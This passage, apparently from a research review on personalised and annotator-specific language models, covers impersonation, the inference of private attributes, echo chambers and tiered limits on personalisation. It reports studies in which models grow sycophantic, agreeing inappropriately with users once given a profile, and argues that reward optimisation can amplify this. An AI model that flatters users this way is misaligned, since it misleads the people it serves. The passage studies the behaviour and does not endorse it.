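Chen and colleagues built their models to study variation in labels, and say they do not aim to impersonate anyone. Their warning about imitation scores above 1 is relevant to impersonation because readers may find an exaggerated copy more convincing than the person's real writing. People can also dislike being imitated even when nobody intends to deceive. Jain and colleagues describe earlier research that fine-tuned models on individuals' social media posts, and many participants found this creepy, invasive and uncanny.

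Chen and colleagues also rule out using such models to infer private attributes. In the study by Jain and colleagues, participants made 90 queries on average, asking whatever they would normally ask a chatbot. When GPT 4.1 Mini inferred their political views from these conversations, 71% of participants rated the result as at least somewhat accurate. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was 45%.

Wrong inferences can also do harm. *Personalisation within bounds* cites a system that built value profiles from people's remarks. It treated "I miss my mum" as a sign of benevolence, and a parent's remark about making their daughter sleep in her own bed as a sign of valuing power and conformity. Written profiles of annotators should therefore describe how someone handles the task, such as whether they check for missing evidence, and leave out guesses about their character. Chen and colleagues' last limit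 is that these models should not replace human judgement when the stakes are high.

### Models that flatter their user

A model fitted to the person it talks to may also become sycophantic, meaning that its replies are too agreeable. Jain and colleagues tested this with requests for personal advice, using a language model to judge the replies. Adding a memory profile of the user increased sycophancy by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, compared with replies generated without context. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when the added conversation was synthetic and had nothing to do with the user, so personal information can't explain every increase.

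Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong or has overlooked something. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how often models accept a claim they should have questioned. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written for fictional users, with and without a one-paragraph profile.

| Context added before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
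|---|---|
| Profile of the same user | +6.97 percentage points |
| Profile of the same user, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 points |
| Long conversation revealing a user's personality | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Long technical conversation | −1.45 points |

A profile of a different user had little effect, so the models were responding to the match between profile and message. The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and up to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A developer can therefore avoid most of the effect by choosing the right model. The users were invented and the messages were designed to invite flattery, so these results don't show how often inappropriate agreement happens in ordinary use.

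Both studies added information to a prompt, and fine-tuning on a person's own ratings could have a different effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimising for a reward increases sycophancy if sycophantic responses are overrepresented among those that score highly. That depends on what people rated. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at replies to invalid claims about morality or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers in open conversations, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one 23.4 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, the difference was −2.3 points. A model trained on someone's judgements of newspaper sentences has little opportunity to learn flattery, but the risk is greater if it is trained on that person's ratings of replies to their own opinions.

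### Narrower choices

A model can also narrow what a person sees without agreeing with them. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, had GPT-4o choose between two Facebook pages that a user already followed, 50 times for each of 1,000 users. One version received no information about the user, while the other received their age and gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. For comparison, the team picked one page from each pair at random.

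The personalised version favoured popular pages by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for the other version, and preserved more of the differences between users. However, it reduced the variety of topics within each user's choices more, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.21. An experiment with 348 people choosing films, books and podcasts found the same trade-off.

A model can exaggerate a person's preferences even if it has learned them perfectly. If a person chooses comedies 60% of the time and dramas 40%, a model that always picks the likelier option will choose only comedies. An annotator-specific model can likewise always answer "neutral" when the annotator only usually does. Developers should therefore compare the variety of the model's answers with the person's own, as well as measuring its accuracy.

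Narrowing political content by topic can also narrow it by opinion. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) used a language model to reorder video recommendations to suit a viewing history. When prompted only to personalise, the model matched both the topics and the ideology of that history. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) argues that personalised language models merely replace one echo chamber shared by everybody with a small one for each user.

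But a system can adapt how it presents information without changing the facts. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes a system that predicts which news sources and rhetorical style a person prefers, then summarises relevant information and rewrites it in that style. The researchers built it to give accurate information, and according to the title, such models can make people's beliefs more accurate. The harm seems to depend more on whether the model adapts its conclusions to the user than on personalisation itself.

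### Bounds on personalisation

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, object that a few developers and researchers usually set the norms for everyone's chatbot. Their earlier framework, in *Personalisation within bounds*, divides these decisions into three tiers:

1. The company that provides the model must block content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material or threats of violence.
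2. That company, or one that builds an application on the model, can add its own restrictions and requirements. It might require several viewpoints on whether to legalise cannabis, for example.
3. Users choose everything else, such as a rude or sarcastic tone.

No tier can override the ones above it. A user could ask for a chatbot that shares their politics, but the application could still require it to mention opposing arguments. The framework shows who imposed each limit, but not where the limits should be.

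It also doesn't account for an annotator whose judgements are used to serve someone else. Suppose a company offers users a model of annotator 2, and a user customises it to defend views that annotator 2 detests. This could comply with all three tiers and still misrepresent annotator 2. Annotators need a say in how models of them are used, with limits that neither the company nor the user can remove.

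### When an annotator-specific model may be used

The evidence and the limits that Chen and colleagues set support using such a model under these conditions:

- The annotator has agreed to be imitated, for named tasks and for a fixed period, and knows who will have access.
- The developer states whether the model copies first or revised answers, and records who removed or changed any of them.
- The developer can delete the annotator's data and retrain every model that used it, including those that used it as rejected examples.
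- Everyone who sees an output knows that a model produced it, and nobody presents it as the annotator's own statement or uses it to infer private traits.
- If the model advises the person it imitates, the developer has tested whether it still corrects that person's mistakes.
- A human makes any decision with serious consequences and can consult the real annotator when the model's answer matters.
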